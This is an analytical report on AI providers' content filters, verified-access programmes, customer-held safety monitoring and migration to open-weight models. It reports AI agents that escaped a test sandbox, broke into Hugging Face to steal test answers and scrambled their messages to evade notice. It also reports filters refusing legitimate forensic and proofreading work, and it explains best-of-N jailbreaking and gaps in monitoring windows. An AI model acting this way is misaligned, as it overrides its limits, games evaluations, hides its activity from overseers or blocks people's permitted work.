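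Rules about notice cannot cover changes that the provider has missed. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues report that the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A faulty filter could go unnoticed in the same way, especially if it affected only one profession. An integrator in medicine or security would therefore still need to run its own tests.

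## Whether verified access and customer-held records reduce the costs

Clearer refusals and better notice help customers work around a filter, but the filter still stops their requests. Verified access loosens the filter for customers whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programmes for security work. Providers also store traffic to look for misuse, which some businesses cannot easily allow, even if their requests are never blocked. Both companies have had to deal with this problem too.

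### Applying for looser security filters

An organisation applies to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program once, on behalf of all its staff. It identifies itself, describes its security work and attests that it has certain security controls. Anthropic then assigns it the highest tier for which it qualifies: Defense Access, Red Team Access or Specialized Access. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, though the reply may be a request for more information. After approval, the organisation's administrators choose which employees get access.

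Anthropic checks an organisation's identity, but may also reject it because its main business is not defensive, because a government could compel it to hand over access, or because it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every new organisation together with the US government.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began as a pilot in February, is now called Daybreak. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported that the company added two tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Red is for penetration testing and writing exploits, and includes GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model. Customers need additional approval to use the stronger GPT-6 Cyber.

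| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Defense Access only, on a paid plan | Blue only, on a paid plan |
| Waiting time | Aims for seven business days | None given |
| What an approval covers | An organisation, or one individual | A particular person or service, project, model and product |
| Models with looser filters | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 on every tier | Blue: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models. Red: also the newest models |
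| Use in products for outside customers | Not yet open | Not allowed, but there is a separate partner programme |

When OpenAI approves one of a company's projects, the company's other projects keep the standard filters. OpenAI says a change to a project's settings can take 15 minutes to work. In the Codex coding tool, each user also has to turn on a switch that is off by default, and an approved analyst who forgets to do so will still get the standard filters.

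Blue customers also have to choose between looser filters and the best models. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards under Blue, so a security team that wants fewer refusals has to use an older model such as GPT-6 Sol. A fallback involves a similar tradeoff, but Blue customers can decide in advance which tasks need the stronger model.

Neither company appears to have published how many organisations apply, how many it approves or how much refusals fall after approval. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the burden verified access removes. Approval doesn't remove all of it. OpenAI warns that some safeguards can still apply on Red, and some customers with an exemption for Claude Opus 4.7 said in April that the exemption did not work through the API.

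### Exemptions for biologists

Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification programme for biologists, but much less about it appears to be public. There seem to be no published tiers, waiting times or approval figures. In a separate grant scheme for rare-disease research, Anthropic said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions", which gives a laboratory little basis for planning. Anthropic also decides which scientists get its subsidised team plan by checking that applicants lead a research group at an academic or nonprofit institution.

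The August update to Fable 5 mostly helped students, patients and clinicians. Virologists and drug designers still depend on exemptions, and they cannot tell from public information whether they are likely to get one. Daybreak doesn't help them because it covers only cybersecurity.

### Thirty days of stored conversations

Before June 2026, some businesses used Claude under zero data retention, but that option ended for the most capable models with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that from 9 June the company kept all requests to these models, and the answers, for 30 days. OpenAI also keeps API data for up to 30 days by default, but it lets approved customers opt out for most purposes.

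Anthropic wanted the records because some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will get through. A filter that checks each version separately and keeps no record cannot detect the pattern. Anthropic's staff could not read stored conversations by default, but a small group of reviewers could in certain cases, such as when an automated system had flagged the content.

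That possibility was a problem for many regulated customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that these customers would have had to add Anthropic to their list of trusted data vendors, notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Some must also follow rules on who may read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing the data would violate privacy rules. Anthropic's account suggests that for some of them the obstacle was extra legal and administrative work rather than a ban.

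However accurate the filters were, a bank that wanted Fable 5 to summarise loan contracts could have lost the use of the model because of the data retention requirement, even if it never triggered a classifier. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that retention would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic still called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

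### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

On 1 September, Anthropic announced a way to keep the records without holding them itself. Suppose a hospital group uses the system, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS):

1. The hospital sets up storage in its own account with a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. It decides who may open the records, logs every access and encrypts them with its own keys.
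2. Staff use Claude as before. The system moves each request and answer into the hospital's storage, after which neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.
3. Automated software examines a rolling window of the stored traffic. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs that someone has stolen the hospital's login details, and AI agents that exceed their instructions.
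4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no requests or answers. The hospital can collect the alert from its storage or feed it into its existing security software.
5. The hospital's own staff look up the conversations and decide what happened. No employee of Anthropic or the cloud company reads them.

EFS is now available to some customers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 24 November that it had entered public beta. A day later, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that eligible organisations would receive instructions for joining and that support for Microsoft's cloud was still to come. In September, Anthropic had promised eligible customers ordinary zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS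 was ready.

EFS solves the storage problem for customers who qualify, but Anthropic says it does not change how the model behaves, so a hospital whose questions trigger the biology filter will still have the same trouble. EFS does help with verified access. The Cyber Verification Program normally requires data retention, but with EFS a bank's security team can now get looser filters without letting Anthropic store its work. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells Claude, the October rules opened the programme only to customers with EFS or an exemption from retention.

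Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, and the customer pays its cloud company for storage. Storing text should be cheap, since an app that sends 100,000 requests a month of 20,000 tokens each would produce about 8 gigabytes. Staff are the larger expense because, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer now has to investigate the alerts. Anthropic's announcement gives no error rate, so the one used here is invented. If one request in 10,000 led to a false alarm and each alarm took half an hour to check, that app would need five hours of work a month. A bank with 100 million requests a month would need 5,000 hours, or about 30 full-time employees.

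Help Net Security also notes that Anthropic has not said how long the rolling window is. An attacker who spread requests over a longer period might escape notice. The system is also weaker if the attacker is the customer or an administrator who controls the alerts. Anthropic describes alerts that go to the customer and mentions none that go to Anthropic itself. The ordinary filters would still check each request, but a patient attacker would already be trying to avoid them.

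### OpenAI's version

OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, two weeks before Anthropic announced EFS. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes software that looks for patterns across requests while the conversations stay in storage the customer controls. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September. Its current API documentation lists the system as an option for zero data retention, and customers must set it up to use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

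The main difference is that OpenAI also receives an alert. The customer gets the full version, while OpenAI sees only the type of activity and its severity, and can use that to decide whether to restrict the account. This protects better against a dishonest customer than alerting the customer alone, but OpenAI may act against an honest customer without having seen the conversation. The customer can appeal, but may have to hand over some of the material that the system was supposed to keep private.

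OpenAI's promise has exceptions too. After written notice, it can exclude particular models from a customer's zero data retention. It may then keep encrypted records on its own servers, normally without human review. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep conversations that its classifiers flag and have people read them. It also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, whatever arrangement the customer has.

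Outsiders cannot easily check either system. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that OpenAI's design was entirely feasible and that verification was the hard part. Gogia also thought zero data retention had moved the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removed it. EFS also moves that burden to the customer.

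### Who is left out

**Small firms.** Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Those companies already have security staff to read alerts and lawyers to review contracts. A five-person company that sells software to clinics probably has neither. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the request form for EFS, says that applying does not guarantee access. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that the June retention rule would still apply to non-enterprise subscribers. Small security firms face another hurdle in the Cyber Verification Program, where Defense Access customers must replace API keys, the fixed passwords that programs use to connect to a provider, with a phishing-resistant login method by 15 December.

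Independent researchers, such as freelance penetration testers, cannot apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access or OpenAI's Red tier, however good their record. OpenAI's Blue tier is open to individuals, but it does not loosen the filters on OpenAI's newest models, and individuals need a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a failed identity check or explain what caused it. OpenAI once removed Blue access from some individuals after finding a fault in its own verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access.

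**Applicants abroad.** OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region and does not approve applicants where it is unavailable. Anthropic publishes no list of excluded countries for its programme, but it considers each applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the technology. A defender in a country with an intrusive government could be rejected on those grounds through no fault of their own.

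A company that discovers a break-in needs help within hours. If it applied to Anthropic that day, it might wait seven business days for an answer. Getting Mythos 5.1 on another company's cloud might take about five more, bringing the total to more than two weeks. Neither provider's rules appear to include an emergency route. Hugging Face, which was blocked during its own break-in, would have needed approval before it happened.

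**Integrators with unverified users.** Both programmes mainly cover a customer's work on its own systems, which excludes the typical integrator. A company that sells a code scanner to thousands of small businesses cannot pass its looser filters on to them. Anthropic lets such companies register their interest but is not yet reviewing applications for products. OpenAI has a partner programme that lets approved security companies, such as Cloudflare and Cisco, build its cyber capabilities into their products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. A new competitor without Cisco's reputation may find it harder to join.

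Anthropic has two partial solutions for integrators. A coding tool that supports the programme can give a user a link to apply personally, so that the looser filters are tied to the verified user and not the tool. A security company can also apply to offer a managed service, in which its employees run the model on a client's systems and hand over only finished work, such as a report or repaired code. Neither would help the hospital app, whose problem is the biology filter.

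### Why providers won't take a customer's word

Providers could avoid most of these gaps by letting customers declare that their work is legitimate, but providers object that attackers would make the same declaration. OpenAI gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to attack it.

Effective verification can let a provider allow requests it would otherwise block. Suppose a request from an unknown customer has a 1% chance of being harmful. With the earlier threshold of 1 in 1,001, the provider blocks it. If verification admits 90% of honest applicants but only 5% of attackers, the odds that an approved customer's request is harmful are 18 times lower (0.90 ÷ 0.05). The chance of harm falls from 1% to about 0.06%, so the provider can allow the request. If approval only required ticking a box, everybody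 would be admitted, the chance would stay at 1%, and the provider would still block the request.

The benefit disappears if attackers can take over approved accounts. If half of attackers could do so, the chance of harm would be about 0.6%, and the provider should go back to blocking the request. These percentages are invented, but Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen enterprise credentials. That risk justifies much of the inconvenience of hardware keys and expiring passwords, even for a freelancer.

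The reply is much weaker for work that providers already consider harmless. In July, Anthropic classed log analysis, incident response and the study of malware as benign, so defenders should not need to prove their identity to do them. A more accurate classifier would help these people without creating an exception for attackers to exploit. It would also help small firms and foreign applicants who cannot pass the checks.

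For exploit writing, however, an emergency pass for anyone who claims to be under attack would be risky. An attacker might need only a few hours of access, so withdrawing it the next day would be too late. It would be safer for the victim to hire a security firm already approved to run the model for clients. That costs money, but the firm could start the same day.

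## Whether blocked customers move to open-weight models

Some blocked customers do move to open-weight models, but in the documented cases they moved particular tasks, not their whole business. Many companies use these models for reasons unrelated to filters, mainly price and privacy. The clearest case of a filter causing a move is the investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face investigation

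The break-in lasted from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, were responsible. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws and had switched off the classifiers that protect its public service. The models escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had used a shared message board to coordinate the attack, although early accounts had described a single rogue agent.

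The agents left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse it with commercial models, which DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The filters blocked the requests. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, they treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one. These blocks were probably errors under Anthropic's July rules.

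The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives a technical account of the attack and the investigation. The attacking agents had split their messages into pieces, scrambled them and compressed them. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets in them, so investigators had to work out the scrambling method and reverse it. GLM-5.2 helped them do this, rebuild the timeline, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said the analysis took hours instead of days.

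Running the model in-house also kept all the attack data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, inside the company. A hosted model would not have done this, even with no filter. Hugging Face sent its feedback to the providers but said the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Few companies could have switched as easily as Hugging Face, which already had the servers and engineers because its business is hosting open-weight models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quoted its chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission", and pointed out that Delangue's business depends on such models.

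Hugging Face moved one urgent task to its own servers, then gained better access to a hosted provider. By 21 July, OpenAI had admitted the company to the trusted access programme and was helping Hugging Face staff use OpenAI's models for defence.

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reported that the case still raised fears that American filters would drive customers to Chinese models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, agreed that the filters had created an opening for competitors, but he wanted providers to control who gets which capabilities instead of removing the filters. These were predictions, and the article gave no count of customers who had left.

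### Why developers choose open-weight models

In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, ran the largest recent survey on the subject, questioning 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. A developer who already uses both can send a blocked request to the open model without leaving the closed provider.

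Developers who chose open models most often named lower cost (30%) or privacy (28%) as their main reason, according to *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026). If each developer gave only one main reason, at most 42% had any other, and blocked requests would be only one of the possibilities. Neither Shrivastava nor SlashData gives a figure for blocked requests.

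Customers also have other motives for choosing open-weight models. Mozilla quotes SlashData's Álvaro Ruiz Cubero as saying that 31% of buyers prioritised licensing terms and 26% ownership. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, which accompanied a survey of more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers, emphasises the freedom to adapt a model to an organisation's needs. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* adds the ability to audit and modify a model. Some respondents who said they wanted control may have been thinking of refusals, but the surveys don't separate refusals from other concerns about control.

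Whether a better filter would keep a customer depends on why the customer wants to leave:

| Reason for moving | Would a more accurate filter help? |
|---|---|
| Blocked requests | Yes, unless the provider blocks the work deliberately |
| Price | Hardly, since Anthropic's newer filters add only about 1% to computing costs |
| Privacy | No, though letting customers store their own records may |
| Customisation | No, because the customer wants to change the model itself |
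| Fear of losing access | Very little, because a government or provider can still withdraw the model |

Mozilla's example of lost access was the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, which lasted about 20 days. Customers had no say in the decision and no remedy. Looser filters would not have protected them, because the government acted after learning of a way around the existing ones. A customer who left over that episode was reacting to the government's response to a weak filter. Hugging Face's investigators, by contrast, had trouble with a filter that blocked too much.

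### What people use open-weight models for

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of customer traffic on the routing service OpenRouter. Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Roleplay, which includes interactive stories and games, made up about 52% of open-weight tokens, and programming came second.

Closed models' share of roleplay tokens also fell during 2025, from about 70% in May to about 42% late in the year. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open models for roleplay partly because content filters restrict these models less. That is plausible, because some hosted models often refuse romantic or sexual scenes.

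It is still a guess about motives. The researchers worked at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and they could not read the requests. Software sorted about 0.25% of the traffic by subject, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. Across open and closed models, only about 15% of roleplay tokens were labeled adult, and nearly 60% fell under roleplaying games. A violent game could still trigger a filter, but most game scenes probably wouldn't. Someone who plays for hours every evening also has good reason to want cheap tokens.

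The timing suggests that new models drove the growth in open-weight use more than filters did. Open-weight use jumped when companies released popular models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and it stayed high afterwards. The pattern continued in 2026. Tunguz, an investor, found that token use surged after launches and put the open-weight share at 69.1% in a recent snapshot. Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models had grown from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March to more than half. The growth started before Claude Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 appeared, so their filters cannot have started it, although they may have added to it later.

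Token counts also exaggerate how many people have switched. A coding agent that reads two million tokens counts as much as 2,000 chats of 1,000 tokens each. Shrivastava reports that closed American providers still led by number of requests, with Google handling 28.7%.

More importantly, OpenRouter's traffic goes to hosted models. A customer who uses GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter has changed provider but has not begun self-hosting. OpenRouter would have no record of a company that ran the model on its own servers, as Hugging Face did, so its data can't be used to measure how much work has moved beyond every provider's control.

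Anthropic could measure the effect of its own filter more directly. When it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter on 7 August, biology customers had far fewer requests blocked, while most other customers saw little change. If biology customers had been leaving because of blocks, their use of Claude should have recovered after that date compared with similar customers in other fields. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. A survey of the customers who left would help to separate the filter's effect from the effects of price changes and new competitors.

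### Alternatives to leaving

A blocked customer has several options cheaper than buying servers, but none suited Hugging Face. Rewording the requests would have meant removing the attack commands the team needed to analyse. Falling back from Fable to Opus would not have helped, since both refused. The company gained trusted access only after the attack. Another hosted model might have accepted the log, but using it would have sent stolen passwords and keys to another outside company.

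Most blocked requests are easier to work around. A fallback model can answer many of them, and rewording may help if the original model itself refused. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, complained that Fable 5 would not proofread his article about the incident and passed the job to a weaker model. The complaint is fair, but a weaker model can proofread an article, and few people would set up a server for an open-weight model just to avoid the switch.

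Verified access works best for planned jobs. A penetration tester can apply before a contract begins, so a week's wait does no harm. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute thinks security teams need something faster: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Lee helped write a post-mortem of the Hugging Face incident and tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for that reason, but his advice is sound for emergencies, when a team cannot wait for approval.

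Switching to another hosted provider requires no hardware. Some of the writers whom Gemini had blocked moved to Claude. A customer can also avoid the original provider's filter by renting an open-weight model from a company that hosts it. The host still receives the data, can apply its own filter and may change the model without notice.

An American customer's access to these options may depend on government policy. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused its requests. This is slightly overstated because non-Chinese open-weight models also exist, but the company would have had fewer strong models to choose from during the attack.

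Often the best solution is to move only the blocked work to a local model. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, Mari DeGrazia advises against using local models for everything, even though she teaches a SANS course on running them and so has an interest in promoting them. She says many tasks can pass back and forth between local and commercial models.

The capability figures support this advice. According to Forlini, GLM-5.2 was reportedly about as capable as Opus 4.8, Fable's fallback for cybersecurity, so a security team might lose little by sending blocked requests to GLM-5.2, but it would lose more by also moving the requests that Fable answers. A customer who understands this will probably keep the hosted model for most work, as Hugging Face seems to have done.

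An open-weight model may also refuse the blocked requests, as Kimi K2.6 and Llama 3.3 sometimes did in the tests described earlier. A customer should therefore try the model on those requests before paying for anything.

### What self-hosting costs

**Hardware.** GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the model, according to Forkast. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token but normally needs all of them in memory. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up about 1,490 gigabytes, which would require at least 19 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Hugging Face used a compressed version that stores most parameters in about four bits each and takes up roughly 370 gigabytes. A server with eight of the same chips could hold this version and have memory left to run it.

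A reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure claimed that four of Nvidia's small desktop AI computers were enough to analyse an attack with GLM-5.2. That setup might suit one investigator, but it would be too slow for a hospital where hundreds of nurses use the model at once.

A business that runs an open-weight model needs staff to install it, keep it running, protect the server and test each new version. In SlashData's survey, developers who used open models complained most often about deployment, scaling, maintenance and infrastructure. The models' performance was among their least common complaints. Only 51% of these developers ran open models in live products, compared with 63% for closed models.

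Large enterprises were only slightly more likely than small businesses to run open models in live products (57% versus 53%), but much more likely to run closed ones (73% versus 54%). SlashData concludes that spending more money will not by itself solve the problem. Another possible explanation is that large companies experiment with open models but prefer closed ones for products that customers rely on.

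Help from a supplier seems to make a big difference. Shrivastava reports that 67% of AI projects of all kinds reached live use with support from an established vendor, compared with 33% of those that organisations built entirely themselves. The organisations that sought help may have differed in other ways, so the help may not explain the whole gap.

The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a broad index of capability, and open models about four months behind on average. The gap is larger on long, complicated jobs. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents, GPT-5.5 completed 83.4% of tasks and the best open model 67.9% (Carey, 2026, in *Mozilla Report*), so the open model failed almost twice as often (32.1% against 16.6%). Newer open and closed models have come out since then.

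The table below estimates monthly costs for the hospital app described earlier, at 100,000 requests a month. It assumes that an eight-chip server rents for $24 an hour, one server can handle the traffic, and half an engineer's time costs $7,500 a month. The hosted open-weight model's price is set at 30% of Fable 5.2's, the ratio Mozilla reported in September for an open model two index points behind Fable 5.

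| Arrangement | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, no blocks | $20,000 |
| Fable 5.2, with 5% of requests blocked as "bio" and passed to Opus 5 | $20,425 |
| Open-weight model on another company's servers | $6,000 |
| Self-hosting on one server | $25,020 |
| Self-hosting on two servers, in case one fails | $42,540 |

The blocks add $425 to a hospital's bill, but moving to the hosted open-weight model saves about $14,000. That saving would be a strong reason to move even if the filter had never blocked anything, so it is hard to tell whether the filter caused a customer to leave.

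Self-hosting costs more than Fable at this volume, so the hospital would probably switch only for privacy or because it had lost access. Self-hosting may be cheaper for larger customers. If the same two servers and half an engineer could handle ten times the traffic, it would cost about a fifth of the $200,000 Fable would charge for that traffic.

A security team that wants a model only for emergencies can spend much less, about $4,000 to rent a server for a week at the same assumed price. The team still has to choose the model, test it and arrange the rental beforehand, because it would lose hours doing this during an attack.

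### How moving changes the risk

Providers can back their filters with a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. That case covers only the traffic that the provider can filter and monitor. When a customer moves to an open-weight model on its own servers, the provider's figures no longer include any harm that results. The Hugging Face attack came from a test that OpenAI ran with its public filters off, so even perfect filtering of customer traffic would not have prevented it.

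A simple calculation shows when customers' departures would cancel the benefit of a filter. Let *p*₀ be the expected harm per request on the hosted model without the filter, *p*₁ the harm with the filter and *p*₂ the harm after a customer moves. If the filter causes a share *m* of requests to move, the average harm per request is:

(1 − *m*)*p*₁ + *m* × *p*₂

The filter lowers total harm if this average is less than *p*₀. When *p*₂ is greater than *p*₁, that means:

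*m* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)

Suppose the model causes ten harmful outcomes per million requests without the filter and one per million with it, while requests that move to open-weight models cause 19 per million. The threshold is (10 − 1) / (19 − 1), or 50%. If half of all requests moved, total harm would return to ten per million, although the provider could still truthfully report one per million on its own service.

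The next table shows how much the answer depends on *p*₂. Each column uses a different invented value of *p*₂, with *p*₀ fixed at ten and *p*₁ at one.

| Share of requests that moves | *p*₂ = 5 | *p*₂ = 10 | *p*₂ = 19 | *p*₂ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 20.8 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 50.5 |
| Benefit disappears at | Never | 100% | 50% | 9% |

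If *p*₂ is no greater than *p*₀, customers who leave would be no riskier than they were before the filter existed. Migration therefore cannot cancel the benefit unless *p*₂ equals *p*₀ and every request moves.

The SlashData survey allows a rough guess at the largest plausible *m*. It found that 29% of developers used only open models. If 42% of those had reasons other than cost and privacy, and all of them had left a hosted model because of filters, *m* would be about 12%. Harm would then be about 3.2 per million with a *p*₂ of 19, far below ten. With a *p*₂ of 100, it would be about 13 per million, so the filter would have increased harm. This assumes every developer sends the same number of requests. It also almost certainly overstates the effect of filters, because many of these developers had other motives or never used a hosted model.

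The formula's weakest assumption is that customers who move resemble those who stay. Attackers have the strongest reason to move, because the filter exists to stop them. In the example, the filter stops nine of the ten harmful requests per million. If the people behind those nine moved to an equally good open-weight model, harm would return to ten per million, even though only nine requests in a million had moved. With an *m* of 0.0009%, the formula would predict almost no change. If the open-weight model worked only a third as well for them, harm would rise from one per million to four.

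Among honest customers who leave, by contrast, deliberate misuse may be much rarer than *p*₀, because *p*₀ is an average that includes attackers. A hospital that buys a server, for example, gives attackers a new target but doesn't add an attacker. A provider that wants to know whether its filter does more harm than good therefore needs to find out which customers leave as well as how many.

The calculation also assumes that customers send the same number of requests after moving, but they could send more because tokens are cheaper. If each request that moved became two, the threshold in the first example would fall from 50% to about 24%.

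Several things could raise *p*₂. A company that runs its own model may have no one watching for stolen passwords or agents that exceed their instructions. Willison notes that users can probably remove any restrictions an open-weight model has. Sherman warns that a Chinese model could contain a backdoor, a hidden weakness that someone exploits later. An incompetent administrator may be a more common problem, because a provider's security staff no longer protect the system.

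The risk may also be lower if the open-weight model is less capable of causing harm, or if the company lets only a few trained employees use it on an isolated network. The company can also run its own filter, with rules that suit its work. A hospital could allow questions about viruses but block requests for exploits, which its nurses don't need. Keeping sensitive records in-house, as Hugging Face did, also removes the risk that an outside provider leaks them.

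The formula leaves out the harm that blocked customers could have prevented. If a filter delays an investigation, an intruder may have more time to steal data, and moving the work to an open-weight model can reduce that harm. But customers who move may encourage companies to release stronger open-weight models, which attackers can use too.

The values also change as open-weight models improve. If they stay about four months behind hosted models, a filter on a new hosted model may give defenders roughly that long before attackers can get similar help from an unfiltered open-weight model. Four months is enough time to fix many software flaws, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine.
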